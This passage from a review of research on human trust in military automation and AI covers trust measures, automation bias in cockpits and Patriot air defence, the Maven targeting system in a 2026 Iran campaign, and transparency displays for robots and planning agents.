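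Timing is another weakness of questionnaires, because people usually fill them in after the task, when they have to remember how they felt and already know how things turned out. Researchers can ask during the task instead, but each question interrupts the work. A trust score also doesn't correspond to a particular level of reliability. Someone who gives a robot 70 out of 100 is not predicting that it will succeed 70 per cent of the time, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether trust is too high or too low.

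### Behaviour

Measuring behaviour avoids the problems of memory and wording, and the simplest way to do it is to count how often people take the machine's advice. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* did this in a flight simulation. It coded accepting a recommendation as trust (1,688 recommendations), and rejecting it, ignoring it or pre-empting it by taking manual control as no trust (6,507). This coding cannot separate people who distrusted the agent from people who were busy or had good reason to disagree. *Teammates Instead of Tools* paired a trust rating with a count of the pictures that operators took by hand when drones could have taken them. It treated these pictures as a sign of distrust, though operators might also have taken them by hand because it was quicker.

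Better measures account for whether the advice was correct. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Researchers also need to know what the person would have decided without help, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains. If the operator and the aid both identify a truck as military, the final answer doesn't show whether the operator relied on the aid. Researchers therefore ask for a first decision, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision.

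This procedure produces two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the machine's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the machine was wrong. Someone who always accepts advice gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second, so the two scores together reveal blind acceptance, which a simple count of accepted advice would treat as trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments up to 2025, distinguishes such measures from measures of mere reliance or trust.

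Researchers still do not agree on terms. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice from an AI and switches, some call this appropriate reliance, others correct AI reliance, and others "beneficial over-reliance". Under one framework, reliance counts as appropriate only if the person and machine together do better than either alone.

The method also works better in a laboratory than in a cockpit. A pilot would have to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and so do the work the machine was supposed to save. Researchers need the correct answer too, and in real operations it may emerge hours later or never.

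### Signals from the body

Physiological measures may let researchers assess trust without interrupting a task to ask questions. Researchers have used brain activity to follow changes in anxiety and vigilance, and cameras to classify emotions from people's faces. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes an experiment in which participants worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in one condition and 84 per cent in the other, but nobody told the participants these figures. They could accept each classification or review the data behind it, so the researchers could compare these choices with the physiological signals.

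A faster heartbeat may come from distrust, but also from effort, fear or a sharp turn. These causes are hardest to tell apart in the aircraft where the military most wants to measure trust this way, though researchers have tried it in training jets.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment that used all three kinds of measure. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four collaborative combat aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet gave a confidence score for each suspected radar site, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the experimenters made the scores misleading, so that decoys looked like real targets. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet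 as they flew, and the rating box blinked if they had not touched it for 45 seconds. They also wore a wrist sensor and completed a version of Schaefer's questionnaire after each mission.

The running score was higher when the machine was more accurate, averaging 3.82 in missions that Scielzo and Lin classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad ones. They also concluded that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust for the rest of it, although their text and their table of missions give different orders of good and bad recommendations for two of the four missions.

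The running score and the questionnaire agreed only partly, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The questionnaire was also moderately correlated with how often participants followed recommendations (0.48) and how accurately they identified targets (0.41), but the running score had no significant relationship with either. The questionnaire's correlations do not show that trust improved performance, because accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance.

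The wrist sensor did worst. The simulator's metal shell blocked much of its signal, and because of mistakes in the procedure, only the pilots' heart data was usable. Their heart rates differed between ordinary flying and the minute around each report on whether an attack had hit a real target. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of the normal variation in the readings. At most, it shows that pilots reacted to news about their attacks, which they might do regardless of what they thought of the machine.

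Such disagreement is to be expected, because each measure captures something different. A questionnaire records an overall impression in hindsight, a running score records a momentary one, behaviour also reflects stakes and workload, and heart rate reflects arousal of any kind. Two studies that both report "higher trust" may therefore have found different things. Konaev and colleagues quote a review that called for urgent work on the variation between measures.

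### One faulty drone among four

A pilot in charge of several drones needs to trust each one according to its own performance. But in 2009 the psychologists Keller and Rice found that errors by one automated aid often lowered people's trust in other aids that were working reliably. Researchers call this the pull-down or contagion effect. A pilot who lost faith in all four drones in a group after one failed would not make full use of the three that still worked.

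Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested the effect on 13 experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, describes the design. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. All the drones performed perfectly in two missions, but in each of the other four, one drone lagged behind in formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike a valuable ground target, then rated trust in the drones and the mental effort each had demanded.

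The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the pilots judged each drone on its own record, which the researchers attributed to the pilots' expertise. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see if this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference. The unreliable drone took more mental effort than the reliable ones, and pilots reported less effort with drones they trusted more.

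The result is encouraging, and the title of the team's paper asks whether the pull-down effect is "overstated". But a study of 13 people can easily miss a modest effect, and the fault was mild and corrected itself. A drone that attacked the wrong building might well change a pilot's opinion of the whole group. The choice of drone for the strike could not have settled the matter, because a pilot whose trust in all three reliable drones had dropped equally would still have picked one of them. The evidence therefore rests on the ratings. Lyons warned against relying on one small study and called for others to repeat it.

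The participants are still a major strength. *Understanding Is Key* points out that most research on trust in automation is done in laboratories with novices who know little about the task and spend little time with the system. Some aspects of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Fighter pilots spend years learning which instruments and wingmen to trust, unlike students asked to watch a few gauges.

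### Four groups of drivers

Differences between people complicate all of these measures. *Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020) describes in full the Army driving study that sorted its participants into four groups. Participants sat in a simulator on a moving platform and followed a lead vehicle around a two-lane circuit while avoiding pedestrians and pressing buttons to classify them. They made five drives of about 12 minutes each, one by hand and four with automation. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and it performed either well or badly. Participants could switch it on and off as they liked.

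The researchers recruited 24 people and analysed the 19 with complete data. They used a statistical model to cluster participants by their traits and first impressions, rather than choosing the groups themselves.

| People | Traits compared with the rest | Response to the automation | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Oldest, outgoing, keen on change, rarely anxious | High trust in good automation, weak reaction to bad; frequent driving errors | Prone to over-trust |
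| 6 | Average, but most emotional about uncertainty | More stress with any automation; sharp loss of trust when full automation was bad; few driving errors | Under-trust |
| 3 | Agreeable, less conscientious | Less stress with automation; trust followed reliability; few driving errors | Best calibrated |
| 4 | Youngest, most anxious, strongest liking for predictability | Loss of trust when automation was bad; frequent driving errors | Bias against automation from the start |

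The Army Research Laboratory's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020) suggests that people who tend to trust automation too much need prompts to take over at the right moments, but that the same kind of prompt could make matters worse for people who already dislike automation.

However, nineteen people are far too few to establish four types, especially when one type has three members and the model sorted people on about a dozen traits. The researchers also used initial trust to form the groups, so differences in starting trust partly reflect the sorting. Their firmest finding is that, across the whole sample, trust rose with reliable automation and fell with unreliable automation on both questionnaires. The evidence that reliability affected some groups more than others was clear on one questionnaire and borderline on the other.

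The camera data also call for caution, because average facial expressions did not differ significantly between the driving conditions. The researchers could not have used them to tell whether the automation was working well. The most outgoing group showed more happiness and more contempt than the others. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that face-reading software would need to account for what is normal for each kind of person, which means someone would still have to give out the questionnaires.

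### Estimating trust as it changes

A machine that adjusts to its operator's trust needs an estimate of it from moment to moment, and it cannot keep stopping to ask. Researchers have therefore built mathematical models that predict trust from what the machine has recently done. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted one to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated team of search robots. In simplified form, the model is

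next trust = a × current trust + b × recent performance + g

Here a is how much of the person's trust carries over from one moment to the next, b is how strongly recent performance changes it, and g is a constant drift. Recent performance is the robots' recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term benchmark. The model switches to different values of a, b and g when performance falls below that benchmark, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

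The robots searched a square 50 kilometres across for 30 survivors. Participants set how widely the robots spread out, trading speed against reliable detection, and did subtractions in their spare moments. They reported each rise or fall in their trust, and each report moved their score by five points. The simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to one session and used it to predict trust in the next.

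About 59 per cent of participants gained and lost trust in roughly similar ways. Another 33 per cent were quick to lose it and slow to regain it, and 8 per cent were the reverse. Models fitted to these groups had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. For the two smaller groups, these errors were also smaller than those of models fitted to each individual, which had fitted quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. A machine might therefore only need to identify a new operator's group. Group size could explain part of this advantage, though, because the worst error among a handful of people tends to be smaller than the worst among 51. The group labels may also be misleading, because the fitted value of b is negative in the group that was quick to lose trust. Taken literally, this means that better performance lowered trust.

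Even an accurate model of this kind predicts how much trust people will report, not whether that trust is justified. If robots found survivors at a steady rate but missed many others, the model's estimate of trust would stay high, even though an operator's trust at that level would be misplaced.

Other models involve no people. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five humans and five robots, in which the "humans" were software that gained and lost trust by fixed rules. Trust was highest, at 73 out of 100, with robots that were only 40 per cent reliable. It was lowest, at 38, with robots that were 90 per cent reliable, although those teams completed the most work. Much of this apparent misplaced trust comes from the starting values, because Kalluri set the simulated humans' initial trust at 70 in the first scenario and 20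 in the second. Trust rose by about 3 points with the less reliable robots and 18 with the more reliable ones. The simulation also reproduced only four of the eight relationships that Kalluri checked against a meta-analysis of real experiments. It is useful for exploring what a set of assumptions implies, but it provides no evidence about how soldiers behave.

Scielzo and Lin hope that estimates of trust will eventually control the cockpit display, so that the machine shows more or less of its reasoning when it detects too much or too little trust. A wrong estimate matters more when the machine has more power to act on it. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that if a jet abruptly took control because it inferred that its pilot was overloaded, it could surprise the pilot and undermine later reliance. But if the jet always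 waited for a lengthy confirmation, it would be of little use when the pilot had passed out. The paper recommends deciding in advance, for each scenario, when the machine may take over.

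## When operators trust the machine too much

Too much trust in a machine usually does no harm until the machine makes a mistake. The operator may then follow a wrong cue or miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s studied both errors, which are forms of automation bias, mostly in simulated cockpits.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias*, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, reports the best-known experiment. Twenty-five airline pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flights, the automation sometimes failed in ways that pilots could notice only by checking the instruments. For example, the flight computer might load a new altitude wrongly. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures.

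The experimenters also programmed the engine display to show a false fire warning. They had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that "virtually all" the pilots shut the engine down, though the figure usually quoted from the study is all of them. In a questionnaire afterwards, pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, so an operator's memory of what the instruments showed may be unreliable evidence in an accident investigation.

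Shutting down an engine is a reasonable response to a fire warning, since ignoring a real fire would be far worse. But checking the other indicators would have taken the pilots a few seconds, and they either did not look or did not act on what they saw. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, a pattern that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also describe in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. This may simply be because conscientious pilots are better at both checking the automation and avoiding errors.

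All the pilots had automation, so the study could not show that the automation caused the misses. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared people with and without it. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

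| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid got right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events that the aid got wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The middle row follows from the other two by subtraction. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Even so, the aid improved their total score, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. It gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6, so it would do more harm than good if the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. In air defence, where an error caused by the aid might be firing at a friendly aircraft, they could easily be more harmful than that.

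The students showed automation bias even though, by the definitions used so far, they trusted the aid too little. They estimated that it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have used it as a substitute for looking, which people can do even with a machine they think is mediocre.

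### Why people stop checking

People are more likely to make this substitution when they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. A person who is steering, talking on the radio and watching a display has to neglect something, and is likely to neglect the display if another system is already monitoring it.

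A good track record has a similar effect, for partly sensible reasons. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to check an alert and the machine is wrong once in 200 alerts. An operator who checks every alert will spend more than an hour for each error found. If engineers improve the machine so that it is wrong once in 2,000 alerts, that rises to about 11 hours. Time pressure discourages checking further, because the operator may have only 20 seconds in total. So operators check least when errors are rare, which makes them least likely to catch an error when one occurs.

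Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists this kind of track record in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 medical review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 and 19.8 per cent correctly. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so they probably overstate how much the software reduced the radiologists' accuracy. They also cannot show how much of the effect came from the ten correct suggestions at the start.

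Participants were less compliant in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with software that recommended one of two manoeuvres. They followed 75 per cent of correct recommendations and 57 per cent of wrong ones. A display designed to show more of the software's reasoning did not significantly change how many errors they noticed.

Tesla's Autopilot is an example from outside the laboratory. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot shortly before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He reported becoming so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In the crash, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts.

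Armed forces often rely on a second person to catch such mistakes. Skitka tested this too, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. Telling people that they must verify the aid's directives did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. People who had automation bias explained to them followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.6 of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second students in these pairs also had arithmetic to do, so a colleague with nothing else to watch might do better, though few military command posts can spare one.

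### The Patriot and the F/A-18

The US Army's Patriot system detects incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire interceptors with or without a person's approval. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots among his main concerns in a last e-mail home.

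The public accounts allow a fairly good reconstruction:

1. Ten days earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed both its crew, so the danger to friendly aircraft was already known.
2. On 2 April, two Patriot batteries detected what they took for an Iraqi missile. An NBC News story, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes an official summary of the investigation in which both reported it to a command centre.
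3. The command centre accepted the reports and concluded that it had to launch an interceptor quickly.
4. It ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to bring its launchers to launch status.
5. Two interceptors left the launchers, and White's aircraft, on its way back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, was in their path.

Accounts differ about what happened between the last two steps. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the battery's software was in automatic mode while its launchers were on standby, so once the crew made the launchers ready, the system fired without a further command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* reports that an operator fired the missiles, but it also wrongly assigns the battery to the Navy. Scharre's version fits the order to the launchers better. If it is right, the crew's fatal mistake was about the state of their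 own system as much as the identity of the target.

Several things went wrong before anyone had to decide whether to trust the machine. First, the batteries misclassified a jet as a missile, and the official summary did not explain why. Riggs (2004), a reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft showed up wrongly on Patriot radars. Two batteries reporting the same threat may have looked like confirmation, but both could have had the same fault because they used the same system.

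The second was the setting, where aircraft far outnumbered missiles. UPI put the number of aircraft over Iraq at more than 1,000 a day, while Riggs reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole war. Many of Patriot's alarms could therefore be false even if it seldom misclassified an aircraft. A crew that judged the system by its success against real missiles would not have known how often it raised false alarms.

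The Army's doctrine and training made it harder for people to catch the error. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. A 2005 Defense Science Board review also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures, which it found badly suited to the mission.

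Kahn and colleagues trace the culture of Patriot units partly to the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher they quote described crews as biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". That trust may have rested on an overstated record. In 1992, congressional auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot's Gulf War engagements.

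Nobody measured the operators' trust, so it is the part of the explanation with the least evidence. The outcome alone does not show over-trust, because a sceptical crew with the same displays, the same orders and only seconds to act might have done the same thing. Changing the operators' attitude would also be the weakest remedy, because the Army could more easily change the default mode by order. Requiring approval did not prevent at least one of the war's Patriot shootdowns, in which the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

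The Navy took a different approach with Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system with similar automatic modes. It taught sailors that parts of the system could fail and assigned several people to identify each contact. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias towards human judgement, although misreading the display under fire does not necessarily mean the crew distrusted it.

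### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how knowledge of AI relates to over-reliance on it. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones and could revise their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn compared the results with participants' familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it.

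People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore move a unit from mild distrust to over-reliance. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

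By contrast, officers sound more cautious than the public in surveys that Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has conducted at American war colleges since 2023. Their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended heavily on how the military would use and oversee them, and some officers were more willing to support such weapons than to trust them. However, these answers may not predict how officers would behave, because the weapons were hypothetical and the students in Skitka's experiment followed an aid's wrong instructions despite having a modest opinion of it.

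Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, make a similar point about the public. They contrast a survey in which 82 per cent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it with drivers who fell asleep while using automated steering. Christianson and Herdt, both serving officers, want the military to monitor its operators as well as its software, but their evidence comes from civilian life, including the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. In those crashes, they find that the manufacturer trusted its flight-control software too much and the regulator trusted the manufacturer too much, which an operator is poorly placed to correct.

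### Maven in the war with Iran

The largest reported test of AI-assisted targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States opened Operation Epic Fury against Iran. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff choose and manage targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They report 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

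A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and staff may have vetted some of the targets before the war. "Generate" could also mean either that software found a new target or that it retrieved an old one from a list. These distinctions matter a great deal for automation bias, because a reviewer can check the machine's ranking against independent evidence if analysts have studied the target for months, but not if the reviewer sees only the machine's summary.

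Kane and Chaudhry worry about the second situation. They argue that a language model's articulate recommendations and precise coordinates invite operators to defer to it. The argument is plausible, although *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the same idea about fluent language as untested in the medical studies it covers. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those results are weak evidence about Maven, because its model works with intelligence data and newer models have appeared since the test.

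Switching between models may be a bigger problem. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a capable automated system went on to trust other systems that might be less capable. Military targeting staff who learned to rely on one model could likewise carry that trust over to its replacement.

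On 16 September, witnesses argued before Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The cockpit and Patriot evidence supports their general point. A person can approve every recommendation and still fail to stop the wrong ones, especially when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them.

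The Pentagon's formal answer is its existing policy, which leaves responsibility with its personnel. The policy establishes who is accountable, but the witnesses asked whether that person can catch a mistake. Officials have also pointed to demand, and in May Breaking Defense reported the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that use of Maven had surged for the strikes on Iran. Heavy use does not show that staff can catch mistakes, since staff who approved everything without reading it would use Maven just as heavily.

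Much of the argument concerns a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Military Times* wrote in March that the strike cast a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The strike is linked to AI because Central Command was using Maven and Claude to produce targets in the same war. That does not establish that either system selected the school, raised its priority or described it wrongly, or that a reviewer accepted a bad recommendation. An old record that still listed the building as a military site, for instance, could have led to the same strike without AI. It could also have misled both the software and the reviewer, and a careful human check against that record would then have found nothing wrong.

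To show that automation bias played a part, investigators would need to know who or what first nominated that target, which evidence the reviewer saw, whether any of it pointed to a school, and how much time the reviewer had. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still urging legislators to ask defence officials how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians from it.

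The Pentagon could also test its reviewers directly. Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could similarly slip known errors into the recommendations during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. If 2 per cent of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught half of them, ten bad targets would get through. The overall approval rate would be 99 per cent, the same as if the machine had made only ten errors and the reviewers had caught them all.

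### Too little trust or too much

The accidents are a biased sample, so counting them cannot show whether operators more often trust machines too much or too little. They make over-trust look like the more serious problem because following bad advice can leave wreckage and lead to an official inquiry. When an operator ignores good advice, the only result may be a missile that got through or a target that a slower method found a day late, and few people will investigate whether the software had been right.

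The war with Iran weakens the claim that the military will not use AI until soldiers trust it, because Central Command used a language model for targeting in the first hours of a major campaign. Kane and Chaudhry expect AI to remain confined to a few early-adopting offices, but they blame a shortage of policy, trained staff and infrastructure. In their argument, trust becomes a problem later, when operators meet failures that nobody had mapped and start to bypass the system. If they are right, hasty deployment could lead operators to trust the system too much at first and too little afterwards.

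The experiments raise a more basic difficulty with trying to fix the problem by adjusting trust. Skitka's students rated their aid lower than it deserved but still followed its wrong advice. Trusting it less might have led them to reject some of its good advice, and trusting it more might have made them check the gauges even less. They lacked the time or the inclination to check them. Under-trust may still be the larger problem where people are free to ignore the machine, but in a targeting cell that has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day, the greater danger is that nobody checks the recommendations.

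## Displays that show what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

An operator with only seconds to check a recommendation might still catch a mistake if the display made it easy to see. This is one hope behind transparency, the degree to which a machine lets its user see its actions, reasons, expectations and limits. US Army researchers have tested the idea in a series of simulations, adding information to a display one layer at a time and recording what people then understood, trusted and accepted.

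### The SAT model

Most of these simulations follow the SAT model, which *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed for the Army Research Laboratory. The model builds on the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of events into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The SAT model lists what a machine should show its operator to help with each.

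At level 1, the machine shows its current state, its goals and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is. In an invented example, a message from a robot that carries a squad's supplies could grow like this:

| Information added | Line added to the message |
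|---|---|
| Level 1: state and plan | Heading for the rally point by the eastern track. Battery at 60 per cent. |
| Level 2: reasoning and constraints | Saving time is the priority. The road is shorter, but rubble blocks it. |
| Level 3: projected outcome | Arrival in 14 minutes with 45 per cent battery. |
| Level 3: uncertainty | Arrival could take up to 25 minutes, because the last report on the track is four hours old. |

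The first line shows that the robot has left the road. The second gives rubble as the reason, so a soldier who knows that engineers cleared it an hour ago can send the robot back. If the squad needs ammunition within ten minutes, the 14-minute forecast shows that somebody will have to carry it. The display also shows that the forecast is uncertain, so the squad knows not to plan around it.

In Endsley's theory each level depends on the one before, but a display can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. A pilot about to hit the ground has time only for something simpler, such as the head-up cue from the F-16's collision-avoidance software. The Army group later extended the model to cover what the person tells the machine.

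Chen and colleagues expected transparency to improve the calibration of trust, not to raise trust in general. Their scheme includes over-trust, under-trust, and a less obvious failure in which an operator rightly rejects bad advice but then makes a different mistake.

They did expect workload to increase, because operators would have more to read. Designers could reduce the added workload by having the machine calculate the forecast, or by showing quantities through the size and opacity of icons instead of text.

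### The supply robot

The Army tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule mentioned earlier. The robot weighs finishing its mission against saving resources for later, then decides whether to move on, go around an obstacle or seek cover.

The first experiment gave little support to the model. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), three groups of 15 college students watched the robot move across a map and answered questions about it. One group saw only the condition of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw zones where shelling, jamming or terrain could help or hinder the robot. The third saw all of this plus a forecast of the resources the robot would have at the end, with faded markings for uncertain zones.

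The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the questions that all of them could answer from their displays. On one trust questionnaire, scores rose only among students who saw the zones without the forecasts, from 57.2 to 60.7. Students with the fullest display went from 61.5 to 60.1, so the two groups ended up almost level. A second questionnaire did not show this pattern, and Boyce and colleagues found no difference in workload.

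The next experiment, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises, had clearer results. Selkowitz and colleagues had each participant use four versions of a redesigned display while also watching a simulated landscape for threats. The first version used icons to show the robot's surroundings, resources and goal, and its estimate of what the squad was doing. The second added the main reason for the robot's plan, such as saving time. The third also showed its predicted arrival time and use of resources, and the fourth also put a halo around any icon whose information was uncertain.

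Trust was highest when the display included the predictions but not the halos. It was significantly higher than with either of the simpler displays, and adding the halos lowered it slightly but not significantly. Participants were also better at predicting what the robot would do, and workload did not differ between the displays. The choice of display accounted for only about 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in scores.

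Participants also understood the robot's reasons better when they saw its predictions as well, although both displays gave the same reasons. Perhaps "saving time" means more to someone who can also see the arrival time and the plan's effect on the battery.

In both experiments, the researchers mainly asked how people felt about the robot and what they knew about it. Participants did not have to accept or reject its advice, so their higher trust could have been better or worse calibrated. The last experiment in the programme, described in Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), dealt with this more directly by having some robots make mistakes. Participants watched several teams of soldiers and robots cross a training course. Some of the robots occasionally misunderstood events, while the soldiers always responded to them correctly.

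Showing more of the robot's reasoning did not make up for these errors, as Konaev and colleagues also noted. Participants who had seen the robot make a mistake continued to rate it as less reliable even when it made no more. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they stayed less confident in their own judgement of the robot for the rest of the trials. More transparency raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

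Well-calibrated trust should fall after a mistake, so this result counts less against the SAT model than it might seem to. Every robot in the experiment also explained its actions, its basic reasons and the outcome it expected. Only the underlying logic was sometimes missing, so the experiment compared a fairly transparent robot with a very transparent one. It does suggest that a good display cannot restore trust in a machine that performs poorly.

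### Choosing between plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions. The experiment was part of IMPACT, a Pentagon-funded project to help one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. An operator in IMPACT chooses a "play", a template such as scouting a route with certain numbers of aircraft and ground vehicles, and one goal of the project was software that could recommend a play.

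In the experiment, college students directed air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the student chose between them. Every student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. One display showed only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included projected outcomes and their uncertainty.

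The agent's preferred plan was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, it was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. Students performed best with the fullest display, accepting more of the agent's good plans and rejecting more of its bad ones. Their trust also rose, and they took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

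Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned display that separated projected outcomes from uncertainty. According to the Army review, students again did best with the most information, including the uncertainty, and again reported no more workload. But this time they took significantly longer to decide.

Showing uncertainty therefore helped in the planning task but not with the supply robot, likely in part because the planners could act on it. If the agent is unsure whether fog will delay an aircraft, planners may choose a boat instead. Someone who is only watching a robot can do little with a halo around an icon that shows uncertainty.

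The planning task also suited transparency particularly well, because the agent's mistakes came from things it did not know, and a list of what it had considered can reveal what is missing. The Army review gives a similar example. An agent plans around three constraints, but an operator who has read the latest intelligence report knows that one no longer matters. A faulty sensor would be much harder to catch this way, because the machine would show sensible reasoning from false data.

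### A convoy and the age of a report

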